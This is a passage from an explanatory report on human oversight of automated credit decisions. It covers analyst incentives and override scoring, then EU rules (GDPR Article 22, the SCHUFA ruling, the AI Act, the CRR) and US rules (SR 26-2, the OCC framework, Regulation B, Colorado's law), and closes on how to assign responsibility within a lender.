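The analyst will also consider what happens to her if she is wrong. Züger and colleagues point out that staff who fear serious consequences for a single bad decision may spend longer on it but be less willing to override the system. Suppose the model puts a bakery's PD at 8% and recommends refusal, but the analyst has good evidence for 4%. If she is right, the lender expects to earn $5,400 on the original terms. But if her manager blames her for any default that follows an override and never notices the profit on her other overrides, refusing is safest for her. The manager should judge her on whether her evidence was sound when she decided,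 and on her results over many loans.

### Paying for volume or for performance

The way reviewers are paid can undermine good rules about authority. Agarwal and Ben-David found that paying loan officers by volume raised default rates. Züger and colleagues expect a reviewer whose bonus depends on the amount lent to take more risk than one rewarded for accurate forecasts. But a bonus that depends only on avoiding defaults encourages analysts to reject every applicant who isn't obviously safe.

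A lender can set the bonus scheme's reward for a repaid loan and penalty for a default in proportion to its own gains and losses. On the bakery's terms, the penalty should be fifteen times the reward. If an analyst gains $10 for each repaid loan and loses $150 for each default, she breaks even at a PD of 6.25%, as the lender does. If the penalty is $50, she gains by approving borrowers with PDs of up to 16.7%. The equal weights that the Chinese lender gave to approvals and defaults from mid-2024 don't guarantee that an officer faces the same trade-off as the lender.

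Even a well-proportioned bonus is slow and noisy, and it also rewards the analyst for approvals that the model would have made without her. The lender could instead reward the accuracy of the PDs she writes in the override log, measured by the squared gap between each PD and the outcome. If she believes a borrower's PD is 10%, she should expect an average squared gap of 0.09 if she writes 10% and 0.0936 if she copies the model's 4%. She therefore does best by writing what she believes, though the difference is so small that the lender would have to average over many loans. The arithmetic holds for any kind of forecast, but it doesn't show that credit analysts would respond to such a bonus.

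### European rules

Lenders also have legal reasons to involve a person, but a rule can call for human involvement without ensuring a careful review.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals from decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a loan can be such a decision. Article 22 allows exceptions, for instance when automation is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In those two cases, the applicant can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. According to Züger and colleagues, Article 22 has led organisations to add people to automated processes as a formality.

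The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023, in a case about the credit bureau SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Züger and colleagues conclude that a process in which a person merely accepts the system's recommendation still counts as automated.

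The case concerned a bureau's score, so applying it to a bank's own model and analysts is an inference, though a reasonable one. The court also set no percentage at which a lender draws too strongly on a score, so a record of the documents an analyst opened is probably better evidence than her override rate.

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about what the person must be able to do. It classes systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, apart from those used to detect fraud. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. A lender that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A system that scores a company is outside this category, but one that scores the bakery's owner personally,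 because he is guaranteeing the loan, probably falls within it.

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, says they will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the list of uses that includes credit assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as part of the reason. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act doesn't displace the GDPR, so the GDPR's Article 22 continues to apply in the meantime.

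Banks that use their own rating models to calculate how much capital they need must also follow the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation. Under Article 172, they must document when staff may override a model's inputs or outputs and who approves this. They must record each override and the person responsible, then analyse how the overridden loans perform, including for each person responsible. Article 174 also requires people to review the model's ratings to find and limit its errors, taking account of relevant information the model leaves out.

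These capital rules come closest to requiring a check on whether a review works, because a bank has to compare overrides with results. They cover ratings of companies as well as individuals. However, this comparison leaves out files in which an analyst should have changed the rating and didn't.

### American rules

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other bank supervisors issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, which replaced guidance from 2011 as the main US guidance on scoring models. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

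SR 26-2 describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by objective, independent experts with enough standing in the bank to bring about changes. It is referring to people who test the model, not people who review individual loans, though the description would also suit a good credit analyst. The guidance doesn't address overrides. A bank could follow it closely, test its scoring model extremely well, and still have analysts who sign whatever the model recommends.

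The guidance excludes generative AI because the agencies consider the technology "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's scoring model but not a language model that drafts the memo around the score. The agencies still expect banks to choose suitable controls for tools that the guidance leaves out. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask banks for information about their use of generative AI. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

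The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework creates no new requirements, and banks don't have to assess themselves against it. In its examples, the OCC rates real-time credit decisions as critical and AI-assisted underwriting as high-risk, one level lower, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The rating depends more on the consequences of a mistake than on how advanced the software is.

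Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that human oversight should be substantive. A reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and the authority to reject or change an action, and having to approve a high volume of actions may undermine the review. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) concludes that naming a human reviewer may not be enough. The OCC framework is the clearest American statement that the quality of the review matters, but it guides examiners' judgment and doesn't bind banks.

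In CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, people familiar with bank examinations said in June that supervisors were asking how banks used AI in lending and what human oversight they had. By October, their questions about AI agents included whether people remained involved in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank can truthfully say that people are involved even if those people check very little.

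American law also gives refused applicants a right to reasons. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B cover business loans as well as consumer loans, though the notice procedures differ for some businesses. A lender that has to state its reasons must give the specific principal ones, and under Regulation B it can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score.

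Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses both a score and a person's judgment must take its reasons for a refusal from the stage at which the applicant failed, either the score or what the analyst considered afterward. If the bakery clears the cutoff and the analyst refuses it because it pays its suppliers late, the lender has to give late payment to suppliers as the reason. A reason such as "The owner seemed unreliable" would hardly be specific enough.

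This duty makes an analyst's refusals easier to check, but a lender that decides every application by machine can also comply if its system produces accurate reasons. Colorado will go further for individuals from 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500, its law SB 26-189 gives people the right to get an explanation, correct their data and have a human review certain automated decisions, including decisions on loans. The rights have limits, and a decision about a corporate borrower isn't a consumer matter, although the law may apply if the lender also assesses an owner or guarantor.

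### Responsibility without control

Züger and colleagues argue that reviewers shouldn't have to accept liability unless they can influence the decision. Risk analysts at the German banks they studied seemed to have that influence, with considerable freedom to reassess a yellow-light file. A credit risk manager insisted that people make the decisions and may approve a borrower despite a poor rating. But interviews can't show how often analysts used that freedom or how well, and staff have an interest in presenting their own judgment as essential.

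The staff also poorly understood the system they were supposed to correct. Managers explained that it followed fixed rules and used no machine learning, while people who used it every day called it AI. Züger and colleagues found that even experts directly involved in lending sometimes greatly overestimated what such systems could do. An analyst who believes the system has learned from thousands of similar borrowers will be slower to question it than one who knows a manager wrote its rules.

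Training could correct this, but European law now requires less of it. The AI Act originally obliged organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the 2026 amendment, organisations only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Züger and colleagues suggest appointing someone to oversee the whole process and keep explaining it to everyone involved.

In corporate lending, responsibility can also become unclear gradually. Legal 500 describes a bank that buys a tool to copy figures out of accounts. The tool begins to flag covenants that a borrower is close to breaching, then drafts parts of the credit memo, and eventually risk ratings start to change with its output. The bank never decided to make the tool part of underwriting, so it hasn't tested it for that purpose or updated the credit policy. Even if a supplier provides the tool, the bank remains accountable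 for how it manages the risks, according to Greenberg Traurig.

A lender can avoid some of this by naming the person responsible for each part of the decision. The owner of the scoring model would answer for its errors, and the owner of the drafting tool would answer for its permitted uses. The analyst would answer for the facts she checked and the overrides she made, and the person who approves the loan would answer for accepting the remaining risk. The analyst's manager would answer for how much time she had. If she has six hours to sign 60 files, or six minutes each, and misses a customer disclosed in note 17 to the accounts, the fault lies mainly with whoever assigned her that many files.
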